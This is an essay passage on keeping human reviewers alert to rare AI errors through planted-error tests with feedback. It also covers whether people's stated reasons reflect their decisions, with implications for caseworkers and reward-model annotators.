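*Threat image projection* is an established way to keep airport security screeners checking when real errors are rare. Software inserts images of weapons into X-ray pictures of passengers' bags. Screeners who spot one learn at once that it was a test, and those who miss one get a message.

People are more likely to miss things that are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people look for objects in cluttered images. People missed 7% of the objects when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. In a 2007 follow-up by Wolfe and colleagues, people found more of the rare objects after short bursts of practice with frequent objects and feedback.

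As AI systems improve and their errors become rarer, reviewers could miss a larger share of those that remain. To counter this, an office could occasionally give a caseworker an already settled claim with deliberately wrong AI advice, then tell her right after she decides whether she caught the error. Feedback seems important. The physicians in the heart-sound trial received none, and few noticed that the AI was failing. When Shaw and Nave gave puzzle-solvers both feedback and payment, people rejected about twice as large a share of the chatbot's wrong answers.

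A wrong denial is harder to define than a weapon in a bag, so the office would need claims whose right outcome is beyond dispute. It would also need enough of them to estimate each caseworker's catch rate precisely. If a caseworker catches 12 of 20 planted errors, her estimated rate is 60%, give or take about 21 points. But each planted claim takes time she could have spent on a real one.

Evidence from visual search suggests that planted errors with feedback can improve verdicts, but it doesn't come from people reviewing written AI advice, and it doesn't address rationales. A caseworker who catches a planted error has probably checked something, but she may still misreport what made her suspicious.

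### Interviews about a single choice

In *A Gap in Nisbett and Wilson's Findings?* (2013), Claire Petitmengin and colleagues tried to improve people's access to their own decisions. They repeated the trick with swapped photographs, but for some choices, before participants had to justify the photograph, a trained interviewer helped them describe how they had chosen. The interviewer took them back to the moment of choosing and asked, for example, what they had looked at first and what had happened next, rather than why they had preferred a face.

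After these interviews, participants detected 80% of the swaps, compared with at most 26% in the original study with photographs. Of these remedies, the interviews come closest to making rationales truer, because far fewer people went on to defend a choice they hadn't made.

A simpler explanation for the result than deeper introspection is that spending several minutes recalling a face makes it easier to notice when a different one appears. Grassi and colleagues found that people sometimes notice a swap without saying so, and they may be more willing to mention it to an interviewer who has been listening closely. Detecting the swap also doesn't prove that the reasons they gave the interviewer were correct.

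This kind of interview needs a trained interviewer and takes far more time than filling in a comment box, so no office could hold one for every claim. It might be worthwhile for a few decisions, such as when an office finds that an "AI-approved" label is swaying its staff and wants to learn how. The interviewer should speak to the caseworker soon after the verdict and ask what she did before asking for her reasons.

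### When giving reasons makes judgement worse

In *Thinking Too Much* (1991), Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler found that thinking about reasons can make judgments worse, although most of these remedies assume it helps. They had students taste five strawberry jams that experts had ranked. The average correlation with the experts was 0.55 for students who simply rated the jams and 0.11 for those who first wrote down why they liked or disliked each one. In a second experiment, students who analysed their reasons were less likely to choose college courses that earlier students had rated highly.

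Wilson and Schooler propose that people write down the reasons that are easiest to put into words, then adjust their preference to match. A student may find it easy to describe a jam as lumpy, and so give lumpiness more weight than she did when she was only tasting. Disagreement with experts is an imperfect measure of error, because a student can't be mistaken about which jam she likes, but giving reasons clearly changed the students' preferences.

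In such a case the rationale comes first and helps produce the verdict, so it may be a true account of a worse decision. Looking for reasons can also introduce a false belief. *Stranger than Fiction* describes a hypothetical shopper, Swati, who has chosen one of several identical pairs of stockings. When asked to explain her choice, she looks for a justification and comes to believe that her pair is the brightest.

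Later tests suggest that the harm depends on the task. Jamin Halberstadt and Gary Levine reported in 1999 that basketball fans predicted game results less accurately after analysing their reasons. In *When Does Explicit Justification Impair Decision Making?* (2000), John McMackin and Paul Slovic found that giving reasons made people worse at judging how much others would like advertisements, but better at estimating quantities they could work out step by step. The benefit of explaining one's steps in Fox and colleagues' review is consistent with this, because many of the tasks had a right answer.

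A caseworker applying benefit rules to a contract will probably gain from having to give reasons, because her task is more like making the estimates. An annotator deciding which of two poems is more moving is more like the students judging the jam. If a developer makes her explain every choice, she may come to prefer whichever poem is easier to praise, and the reward model will learn that preference. The developer could instead collect most choices without reasons and have a separate group of annotators explain theirs, to see whether explaining changes which poem people choose.
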